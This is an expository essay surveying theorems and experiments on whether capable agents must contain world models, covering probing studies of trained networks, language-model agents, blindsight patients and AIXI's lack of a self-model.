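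The results are harder to interpret when the agent cannot see the whole state. Cifuentes proved that the theorem still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals can refer to hidden states. For example, the examiner can ask a blindfolded robot to choose between "the door opens at most three times" and "the door opens more than three times". To choose well, the robot needs to know the odds, even though it will never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes admits that the result can fail if goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an agent can be perfect at such goals without knowing anything about the hidden states.

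Nayebi's tests do refer to observations. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so good performance on these tests no longer reveals the transition function. But it does require the agent to remember differences that matter for its later choices, like the one recorded in the gardener's note about frost. Suppose the caretaker sometimes bolts the door, and the robot can't see the bolt but may have seen the caretaker walk past with the key. The door is less likely to open after that, so a robot that bets well on the door must remember whether it saw the caretaker.

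Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, add the assumption that an examiner can restart the situation and recreate the same history before asking another question. They show that an agent that is perfect at a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. Accepting a restart close to the intended situation, rather than requiring an exact match, adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of attempts needed.

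### Fewer goals, or only one

The extraction uses only a small part of the enormous set of goals up to a given depth. For each transition, Richens and colleagues need about one either-or goal per try. But each goal combines a huge number of sequences, since a door can open three times in ten pushes in many different orders. Cifuentes showed that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as "the door opens on the first push" or "the door stays shut for $s$ pushes in a row".

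The sticky door has a chance $p = 0.3$ of opening on each try. The chance that it stays shut three times in a row is $0.7^3$, or about 0.34, and the chance that it stays shut four times in a row is about 0.24. A perfect robot will therefore bet on three failures over one success, but on one success over four failures. We can infer from these two choices that $p$ is between about 0.28 and 0.32. The guaranteed error also shrinks faster with depth than in the original theorem.

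Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, wanted to avoid this class of goals altogether, which they think "feels unnatural". Their agent has a single goal, which is to collect as much reward as possible, where some states are more rewarding than others. They ask how much someone who knows nothing about the environment would learn from being told which policy is best in it. If there are $n$ states and $m$ actions, the answer is exactly

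$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits.

The formula comes from counting policies. If a policy chooses one of 5 actions in each of 20 states, there are $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, possible policies. In almost every environment, exactly one of them is best. Each policy is equally likely to be the best, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore means identifying one of 95 trillion equally likely possibilities. The calculation assumes that the agent is perfect, has no memory, sees the whole state and never acts at random.

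The information can be ordinary. In a blog post about the result, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about …*, Harwood's group imagine a mouse that always chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. Anyone who knows that the mouse always finds the cheese can infer that the cheese is in the yellow boxes. By the same measure, a perfect controller with two states and two actions, like a thermostat, carries two bits of information.

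A full description of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions requires 1,900 separate probabilities, so 46 bits is less than one bit per 40 probabilities. According to the post, the result is far from showing that the information inside an agent has the form of a world model. For an agent with one goal, the formula establishes only the least demanding grade of model, in which behaviour carries some information about the world.

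The formula holds even for an agent that cares only about the next step, provided that the agent might start in any state. This does not contradict the result about myopic agents, because the two results measure different things. When the robot presses the left button, an observer who knew nothing learns that left is at least as good as right, but not how likely either button is to work.

### New goals and changed environments

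In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, one that includes which things cause which others. Comparing this with the later result about new goals, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one.

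Suppose a heating controller's record of each state includes the room's temperature and the reading on a wall thermometer, which always rise and fall together. To achieve any goal about these two quantities, the controller needs the probabilities of how they will change after each action. It doesn't need information about which quantity determines the other, because the probabilities can be the same either way. If somebody then holds a warm hand against the thermometer, the old probabilities give the controller no basis for deciding whether to leave the boiler on. It would leave the boiler on if it also had the information that the temperature determines the reading.

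The model recovered from an agent's policy also leaves out some causal knowledge. Nayebi shows that it predicts what is likely to happen if the agent takes a given action, but not, in general, what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, the model may include the fact that a harder push opens the door 60% of the time. But if the robot pushes the door and it stays shut, a harder push would not necessarily have had a 60% chance of working that time, because somebody may have bolted the door.

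### How many real agents qualify

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions from the present state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails at a higher rate. This is because small losses compound over a long sequence. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 69 stages in a row does only about half as well as possible overall.

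Lu and colleagues' result weakens one consequence of the theorem but does not refute it, because the theorem concerns agents with a given failure rate at a given depth. Richens and colleagues note that the recovered model can be as accurate as we like, even with a high failure rate, if the depth is great enough. But Lu and colleagues' result means that an imperfect agent of this kind cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed limit as the depth increases without end.

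Lu and colleagues propose examining one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If an agent does well enough on these goals, their method is guaranteed to estimate the probability accurately from its policy, even if the agent performs badly on other goals. In one comparison at depth 100, the method guaranteed an error of at most 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the original bound. The improvement holds mainly for low failure rates and moderate depths, because part of their bound depends on the failure rate and does not shrink as depth grows.

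They also tested the method in a maze with 625 squares, again using agents that planned with an explicit model. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent collected the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. The agent often got stuck in a loop when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

The method's drawback is that the examiner must already know the true probability of a transition, or have a good estimate of it, to decide whether the transition passes. Lu and colleagues argue that some outside check is unavoidable. If a robot always bets that the sticky door will open more than nine times in ten, an examiner who trusts the robot will conclude that the door nearly always opens. The robot's bets would be excellent if that were true, but it isn't. An examiner can infer the true probabilities from an agent's choices only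 if there are grounds to think the agent is competent.

Another limitation is that the theorem compares the robot with the best possible agent from its first action. A robot that has never seen the door might reasonably push it a few times before choosing a light. The examiner's goals do not allow this, so the robot would have to guess and would do badly on some goals. Yet people would call a robot very capable if it could enter an unfamiliar building, try the doors and soon find its way around. Such a robot may need a model once it has explored, but the theorem does not show that it needs one beforehand. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn as they go where nobody can model the environment in advance.

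The examiner's goals are also an odd test of foresight. Cifuentes points out that, after choosing a light, the robot can move at random until it happens to reach the door and push it. It only has to work out which alternative is more likely. Greater depth makes the test more sensitive to the exact probability but does not require the robot to find longer or cleverer routes. The theorem therefore shows that an agent that passes must have information about the probabilities, but it shows much less about how the agent would behave when it has to plan a route against a deadline.

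Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple goals would also be enough to recover a model, and ordinary tasks may be among them. Until someone identifies sets that resemble the tasks people give to robots and AI assistants, it is uncertain how many useful agents the theorem covers.

### A robot with a giant table

The obvious objection to the theorem is that a robot could pass the test with a table that lists the right action for every goal and situation, like the table in which the noughts and crosses program looks up its moves.

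Such a table would be too large to build if it had to cover all possible goals. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 state-action pairs, and any set of them can be the target of a subgoal. That gives $2^{100}$ possible targets, or about $10^{30}$, without counting goals that require the robot to achieve two things in a row. The blog post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* makes the same point about imitating an agent. An infinite table of situations and responses could do so perfectly, but real machine learning systems have limited memory.

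The table needed for the proof is much smaller. There are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so with ten tries and a separate entry for each relevant value of $k$, the examiner can ask about 20,000 questions. A further 400 entries would guide the robot from any state to any other. A cheap computer could store all of this. The robot would pass every test used in the extraction, and the examiner would recover a reasonably accurate model from it.

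This robot has an implicit model by the definition used here, because anyone can work out from its choices what each action leads to. I think that is correct, but having an implicit model in this sense implies little about what the robot can do. It cannot carry out an instruction that isn't in the table, even if the table contains all the information needed to work out how. If somebody oils the door so that it opens 80% of the time, a robot that plans with a transition function can change one probability and then act correctly on every goal that involves the door. The robot with the table has to rewrite every affected entry, and it can't tell which ones those are.

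Richens and colleagues leave open whether the agent plans with its model, and they make no deeper claims about what it knows. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain" is more accurate than "need", since the robot with the table contains a model but manages without consulting it.

They also write that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true in the sense that every agent covered by the theorem ends up with a policy that contains a model, but it does not mean that engineers must build a model into the agent or train it to make predictions.

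The table becomes more like a model if the robot has to save memory. For each transition, the ten answers start as red and switch to green at some value of $k$, so the robot can store only that value. Dividing it by ten gives an estimate of the transition probability, so a list of 2,000 such values is a rough transition function stored in the robot. An agent that has to handle far more goals than it has room to memorise has an even greater need to store something general. Nobody has proved that it must store a world model in this form, so researchers also have to look inside particular agents.

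## What is found inside agents trained without a model

A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, and reading them would not show whether it contains a model. When the network receives an input, each of its units produces another number, called an activation, and the network computes its next action from these activations. Researchers look for models by trying to read facts about the world from the activations, then changing the activations to see whether the agent acts differently. These methods require access to the agent's internals, whereas Richens and colleagues' procedure needs only its choices.

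### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose the delivery robot's network has just two units. Their activations are 3 and 1 when the sticky door is open, and 1 and 2 when it is shut. A probe is a simple program that learns to tell from the activations which is the case. A linear probe multiplies each activation $g_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$w \cdot g = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$$

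With weights of 1 and −1, the total is 2 when the door is open and −1 when it is shut. Real probes read many more activations, and researchers test them on recordings they did not use for training.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it. A heating controller might log the outdoor temperature every minute but never use the log. Anyone could read the temperature from its memory, but altering the log would not affect the boiler. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about language models, and tests for use by intervening on the activations. An experimenter could do the same with the robot by waiting until the door is shut and adding twice the probe's weights to the activations. This changes them from 1 and 2 to 3 and 0, which the probe reads as "open". If the robot now drives straight at the shut door, it was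 using this information.

Both methods need controls. A powerful probe might compute the fact itself, so researchers also train probes on the raw input or on an untrained network. An intervention might change behaviour merely by disrupting the network, so they also try random changes of the same size.

### Blind robots that remember walls

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind simulated robots to cross copies of real houses in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. Each robot received its position and heading, and the position of its destination, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop. It also had no sense of touch, so it could detect a wall only when a forward step did not move it as usual. The robots earned reward for getting closer to the destination and for reaching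 it. Their network was general-purpose, with a memory but no part designed to hold a map.

In houses they had never visited, the robots reached the destination 95% of the time. Their routes scored 63% on a measure that gives 100% to a robot that always arrives by the shortest route. Wijmans and colleagues also programmed a robot to head for the destination and follow any wall it hit. Even when it was told the better way to turn at each wall, it scored 46% on the same measure. When they stopped the trained robots from using their memory, success fell to almost zero. Success rose as they let the memory cover more steps, up to about a thousand.

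A linear probe of the memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the robot had just hit something. A more elaborate program then used the robot's memory at the end of the journey to draw the floor plan around the route. The drawings overlapped the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for drawings made from an untrained network's memory.

Wijmans and colleagues also placed a second robot, which had learned to use such memories, at the original starting point and gave it a copy of the finished memory. The second robot scored 85%, often by skipping detours the first robot had made. Robots given a blank memory, or one from an untrained network, scored about 13 points less, so the memory's contents account for a little over half of the improvement. The memory was equally useful for the journey back.

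The robots' sensor already gave them a running total like the desert ant's, so the copied memory must have supplied something else, most likely where the walls and openings were. This is closer to what the commuter needs when the bridge is closed. But the transplant shows only that another trained network can use the information. If the first robot changed course when a wall was moved in its memory, that would be better evidence that it uses the information itself.

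The maps were also incomplete, since the robots tended to forget loops that had led nowhere. A robot trained in a single house, with the same coordinates every time, memorised the shortest routes instead. It always succeeded in that house and never in a new one. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in robots with a depth camera. They suspect that sight made easier solutions available.

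### A model-free player that plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game without a built-in model. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of an eight-by-eight board. The network updates this memory three times before each move.

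Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's memory, each using just the 32 numbers for the square in question, did far better than probes trained only on the board.

When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a short route appears first but is blocked, and a longer one replaces it. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for the first five moves, the probes' predictions improved as the network kept updating its memory. This suggests that the network was still forming its plan.

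They then built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the probe's weights for "the player never steps here" at the squares of the short path, and the weights for stepping onto a square at the start of the long path. The player solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size had this effect in 28% to 34% of cases. In another 200 levels, the same technique made the player push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

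These plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent became able to solve more levels when given extra time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that parts of a similar Sokoban network represent the tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or much later.

This is the clearest case of an agent that was trained without a model but uses one to make decisions. The evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them is strong, while the evidence that it evaluates them comes mostly from examples. The probes also reveal only what will happen if the player continues as it intends, not what every possible push would do. But to abandon a blocked route, the network must contain some information about where pushes lead.

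The network's memory has the same layout as the board, which gave it a large advantage. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network, and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

### Good predictions of orbits from the wrong laws

Newton's law makes the gravitational force between a planet and its sun proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could learn this law by predicting orbits, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

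Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict forces, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points on some orbits. A network that already used something like Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one gave poor answers. They then gave it more examples, from 10,000 solar systems, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they gave a comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

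This network only predicts, so it is not an agent. Unlike a probe, the test shows how the network generalises after further training. A network might contain information that this training does not use.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the input did not show that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added a little noise during training. A network that received the last 100 positions then learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. Probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the forces less well. When the network received only the last two positions, probes could read the forces better than the dimensions of the ellipse.

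The ellipse-fitting network made better predictions. An ellipse is enough to predict the path of an undisturbed planet, and it is less sensitive to small errors than a calculation from forces. If a passing star pulled a planet off course, the old ellipse would be wrong, but the law of force would still apply. Liu and colleagues expect that only a network that has learned the forces would predict well after such a change, but they did not test this. They also did not intervene on the activations, so they did not show that either network uses the quantities the probes found.

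### A taxi with a good map

An agent that has a model may still fail under unfamiliar conditions. In 2024, Vafa and other researchers trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The best network chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes was full of impossible streets. They concluded that the network was far from having learned the real map.

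Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the network. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could detect it from the activations at least 90% of the time. They then edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position to another intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network chose the right turn for the new position. It chose that turn in 8% of tests when they used random intersections for the edit, and in none without an edit.

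The network made these errors because it sometimes lost track of its location. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and another can become stronger than it. The network then picks a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. Rides this long were rare in training but common in the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern throughout, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

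Other taxi networks lacked a map. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, one trained on random wandering and the other on routes close to the shortest. They could reliably infer the taxi's location from the network trained on short routes at only 17% of intersections, although that network did represent the direction of the destination. When they kept forcing the taxis off course, the network trained on wandering still reached 63% of its destinations and the other reached almost none.

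### Recent tests of language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions it writes and returns the results as text. Developers have begun to train such agents to predict those results, hoping that better predictions will lead to better actions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model with seven billion parameters predicted and acted in a text game about household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin.

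One version earned reward when its predictions resembled what really happened next. Another earned reward for resembling an observation from some unrelated moment, and a third by coin toss. None earned reward for completing tasks. These are the results when the game supplied a list of permitted actions:

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed per attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts |
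|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Correct observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training an agent on mismatched observations made its predictions much worse than an untrained agent's, but tripled its success rate. Without the list of actions, the agent trained on correct observations did worse than the other two trained agents. All the trained agents considered more options and spent less time repeating themselves, which probably explains much of their improvement.

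The experiment shows that an agent can become more successful while its stated predictions get worse. It is weaker evidence about the information inside the agent, because the mismatched training may have taught the model to answer prediction questions badly without changing whatever guides its actions. But in an experiment with Rubik's cubes that Che and colleagues cite, training a model to predict the state of the cube made the state easier to read with a probe, and models in which it was easier to read gained more from later training.

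An agent can also have information that doesn't guide its actions. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) told language models with eight and nine billion parameters to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally, the agent received a message that a file's lock had changed. The message didn't include the new state, so the agent had to work it out from earlier messages.

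When the smaller model acted without first writing out its reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete files broke the rule. Of 112 violations involving the files to be archived, 106 were on files that the model had last seen described as locked and that had not changed since, so most of these errors did not come from losing track of changes. In separate tests, the model almost always answered correctly when asked about such files, but after a change its answers tended to follow the outdated description.

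Writing out reasoning before each action reduced the violation rate to about 2%. On one set of saved situations, an accurate table of the locks reduced the rate from 49% to 32%, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning written for a version of the situation in which a locked file was unlocked. The smaller model then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used its own reasoning. Written reasoning therefore seems to update the relevant facts and connect them to the choice of action.

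Other tests showed similar gaps. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), a probe could read which of an agent's calls to outside programs depended on which others, but changing the relevant activations did not change the agent's next call. In a preliminary check in *STAGE* (2026), a probe could read the target from a robot-control model's activations, but editing those activations had little effect on the robot's movements. According to *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents that could consult a separate world model rarely did so, and most did worse on average with it.

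*World Agent* (2026) put eight language models in charge of keeping a simulated world running. Their scores fell as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and all eight scored lowest on checking causes and effects. Che's group and Mouseli and Moayedi used small open models, and results from such models may not carry over to the most capable agents. None of these studies examined the internals of those agents.

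### Partial models or rules of thumb

One explanation for these mixed results is that success requires only a partial model, shaped by the task. The blind robots kept the parts of a house that mattered for their journey, and the orbit predictor of Liu and colleagues needed only an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The taxi network likewise has similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns, so confusing two of them often does no harm.

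Sceptics suspect that an apparent model may be a collection of rules of thumb, each of which works in some of the situations the network met in training. The robot that had memorised one house and the orbit network with its five laws both fit this description. Such a collection can be very accurate until conditions change.

There is no sharp line between the two explanations, because a rule of thumb that covers enough situations is hard to tell from a partial model. They do predict different results when the same information is put to a new use. If a network learned separate rules for separate games, we would not expect the games to share a representation of the board. But Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on several variants of Othello with different rules and found that the variants did share one. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's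 representation of the board in another almost as effectively as a probe trained on the second game. Bush and colleagues also gave examples in which the Sokoban player adjusted its plans when they added or removed walls during play.

I think the evidence favours partial models for the Sokoban player and the taxi that learned from wandering, since interventions changed their behaviour as we would expect if they had such models. Rules of thumb better describe the one-house robot and perhaps the first orbit network. Much of the difference seems to come from training. Memorised routes were enough in one house but useless across many, and a taxi that had only seen short routes had little need to learn the streets beside them. This roughly fits Wentworth's argument about a memory that must serve many purposes, although the sighted robots trained in many houses may be an exception.

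Even a good model does not guarantee success. Beckmann and colleagues found that smaller taxi networks trained on wandering made fewer illegal turns than the large one because they lost their place less often, although their maps were no better overall.

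## Whether an agent must be aware of the world or of itself

The Sokoban network forms plans and acts on them. Hardly anyone thinks it experiences the boxes it pushes, though nobody has a way to check. People can report what they see, so the best evidence on whether perceiving and acting require phenomenal consciousness comes from patients with brain damage, some of whom act on things they say they cannot see.

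### Acting on what one does not report seeing

A patient known as TN had two strokes that destroyed his primary visual cortex, first on one side of the brain and then on the other. This area receives most of the signals from the eyes, and losing it left TN clinically blind across his whole field of view. National Geographic's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly with no visual awareness* reports that he repeatedly failed to notice bright circles on a dark screen. Yet when researchers showed him a metre-long rod on a wall, he could always tell whether it was horizontal, vertical or diagonal.

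De Gelder and colleagues then had TN walk down a long corridor scattered with bins, boxes and tripods (*Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, 2008). He walked around them all without touching any. The researchers concluded that pathways from the eyes that bypass the visual cortex can guide skilled movement without any awareness of seeing. TN might have been listening for echoes, but CORDIS, the EU's research news service, considers this extremely unlikely because the corridor was silent. A bigger limitation is that the study tested only one man, and hardly anyone else has the same injury.

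Another patient, DF, lost much of her vision in 1988, when a faulty water heater poisoned her with carbon monoxide. She could still see colours and textures but could not recognise shapes. In "A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them" (1991), Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues gave her a card and placed her in front of a slot that they could turn to any angle. When they asked her to hold the card at the same angle as the slot without reaching towards it, her answers were close to random, and she did no better at describing the angle in words. But she could post the card through the slot almost as accurately as healthy people, and she began turning it the right way early in the reach, before she could have felt the slot.

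Milner and Goodale proposed that the brain has one visual pathway for recognising things and another for guiding movement, and that DF had lost only the first. The second pathway seems to work only on what is in view. When the experimenters hid an object and made DF wait two seconds before showing how she would have picked it up, her grip no longer matched its size. Healthy people's grip still matched after much longer delays.

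Touch may also have helped DF. In 2012 Thomas Schenk had her reach for objects that she saw in a mirror. When there was nothing for her fingers to close on, her grip was no more accurate than her spoken judgements. Milner and Goodale replied that people whose hands never meet an object soon start to mime grasping instead of actually trying to grasp. But even if DF needs touch to keep her hand calibrated, she could not have learned the size of the next object by touching the last one.

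These results are narrower than the phrase "action without awareness" suggests. TN understood a request to walk down a corridor, and DF knew there was a slot and meant to post a card through it. They apparently lacked awareness only of the particular details that steered their movements. Their cases are good evidence that a person can use such details without experiencing them, but not that an agent could do everything a person does without experiencing anything.

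### Whether blindsight is faint conscious vision

The psychologist Larry Weiskrantz introduced the word "blindsight" for abilities like TN's. The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a traffic accident at the age of eight, and with it the right half of his visual field. As a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. In experiments, he says he sees nothing on that side, but when he has to guess which way a spot is moving, he can be right almost every time.

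Phillips (2021) argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that patients like GY do see, but so faintly and strangely that they don't call it seeing. The argument relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to report it.

Suppose that looking at a screen produces an internal signal. With nothing on the screen, its strength varies around an average of 0. With a faint flash, it varies around 2, where one unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the signal usually varies. The gap between the two averages, $d'$, measures how sensitive the person is to the flash. The person also needs a criterion, the strength at which he or she is willing to say "I saw it". With a cautious criterion of 3, the person will report only 16% of the flashes. But if the experimenter shows a flash in one of two intervals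 and asks which one, the person only has to pick the stronger signal. The probability of being right is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.41) \approx 0.92$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than $x$ standard deviations above its average. Someone who denies seeing five flashes out of six can therefore place 92% of them in the right interval, even though a single signal lies behind both answers.

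GY's answers fit this pattern. His criterion was about two units above the neutral point when he had to say yes or no, as in the example, and about zero when he had to choose between two intervals. For moving stimuli, this difference in caution is enough to explain the gap between what he reported and what he could do.

Other findings are harder for Phillips to explain. In one experiment, researchers showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind person might tell whether a traffic light means stop by its position, and someone who cannot recognise shapes might tell by its colour. Both would be right, though they see quite different things. If GY's experience on the blind side is unlike ordinary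 vision, he might reasonably be more reluctant to call it seeing.

In another experiment, GY had to say where a striped pattern did *not* appear. When the pattern had high contrast, he still chose its actual position 62% of the time, compared with 64% when he was asked to find it. This looks like the effect of unconscious information that he could not control. Phillips suggests instead that GY answered as usual unless he judged that he had seen the pattern, which he rarely did, and only then chose the other position.

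Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. But GY can also tell one pattern from another, and a vague feeling that something is there would not help him do that. They also point out that the 43% and the 3% come from the same man in the same experiment, so general caution cannot explain the difference. GY was as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side as on the sighted side, which suggests he knew he was doing well overall. But his high bets on the blind side were a poorer guide to which answers were right, even after years of taking part in such studies. If he had a faint experience to go on, we would expect him to have learned to use it.

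Michel and Lau's main objection is that Phillips treats the criterion only as a decision about what to report. They think there is also a perceptual criterion, a level below which brain activity produces no experience, whatever the person decides to say. For example, the neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire while someone is reading, but the reader doesn't faintly see an elephant. If damage to the visual cortex leaves signals below this level, GY's cautious reports that he experienced nothing are accurate. Signal detection theory cannot distinguish between the two accounts, since both kinds of criterion affect a person's answers in the same way.

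Evidence from other patients is mixed. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual results with a patient, GR, but found in a third experiment that her ability seemed to depend on conscious but severely degraded vision. According to a 2022 review, *The nature of blindsight*, some patients do better when they have to report being "aware" of something rather than "seeing" it. But Michel and Lau describe a patient who performed at chance in four of five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time, so reported awareness doesn't always accompany the ability it is supposed to explain.

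Phillips's argument is about considered choices between alternatives, and he deliberately leaves out movements that vision adjusts from moment to moment. TN's walk and DF's posting therefore remain evidence for unconscious control even if Phillips is right about GY. Phillips holds that these patients do not choose between alternatives without experience. Even if that is true, such choices may not require experience in something built differently.

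### Agency with and without experience

Many philosophical accounts of agency don't mention experience. In "Reinforcement learning and artificial agency", the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reward satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that also use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. If the Sokoban network compares possible routes by their consequences, it would come close to this second form of agency, whether or not it has experiences. Burge's view that agency came before perception also suggests that agency doesn't require experience.

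Helen Steward requires more of an agent in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). It must be able to move its own body, have at least simple states such as wanting or perceiving, settle for itself some matters about how its body moves, and be a centre of some form of subjectivity. Many animals meet these conditions, but a thermostat does not. In her view, a machine whose every movement follows from earlier events settles nothing, because those events have already settled how it moves.

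These accounts disagree less about what systems can do than about which systems count as agents. If two robots posted cards through slots equally well but only one had experiences, Steward would call at most the one with experiences an agent. The broader definition used here does not require an agent to have experiences.

Blindsight offers some support for the view that, in practice, nothing can act as flexibly as an animal without being conscious. Patients seem to make little use of their remaining vision outside the laboratory, and Michel and Lau know of no evidence that they use it in everyday life. GY guessed only when an experimenter prompted him. Perhaps people act on their own initiative only on what they consciously see. But an injury to the visual cortex removes much visual information along with the experience, so we cannot tell which loss makes the patients passive. There is also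 no obvious reason why an engineer could not connect a system's sensors to its decisions so that it acts without a prompt.

### An optimal agent with no place for itself

Situational awareness, unlike experience, clearly requires a self-model. An agent can be extremely capable without one, at least on paper. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a definition of the best possible agent for an unknown environment. At each step AIXI sends out an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which includes a reward $r$. It chooses the action at step $k$ by the rule

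$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum is the world model. Each $q$ is a computer program that takes AIXI's actions as input and produces percepts as output, so it is a hypothesis about how the environment works. AIXI considers every program that fits what it has observed so far. A program's weight depends on its length in bits, $\ell(q)$, so that a program one bit shorter counts twice as much. In the rest of the formula, AIXI plans by considering each possible sequence of actions and percepts up to the final step $m$, adding up the rewards, and picking the action with the highest expected total.

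AIXI appears in this formula only as the thing that chooses actions. Every program $q$ in the sum describes the environment that receives those actions and returns percepts, and none describes the computation that selects the actions. No $q$ could describe that computation exactly, because each $q$ is an ordinary program and AIXI's choices would take an infinite amount of computation, which is also why real computers can run only approximations of AIXI.

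The separation does no harm in chess, where no move can damage the player. But suppose that an approximation of AIXI controls a robot that earns 1 point each time it presses a button. With 11 steps left, it would earn 11 points by pressing the button every time. It could instead spend one step pulling a chip out of a nearby cabinet for 3 points, but the chip is part of the computer that controls the robot. If the most likely programs treat the cabinet like any other, they predict that the robot can pull out the chip and then press the button ten times, for a total of 13 points. The robot therefore pulls out the chip, earns 3 points and never moves again. The error comes from the later $\max$ signs, which are correct only if something will still be there to choose the best action at every remaining step.

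AIXI can partly make up for this. Some of its programs predict no more points after the chip comes out, and these gain weight if the robot has had smaller accidents, such as a loose wire that made its arm stop responding. AIXI can then learn to protect the cabinet as it would protect the button, as a part of the environment on which its points depend. But it cannot learn from the chip coming out, because it will not be running afterwards.

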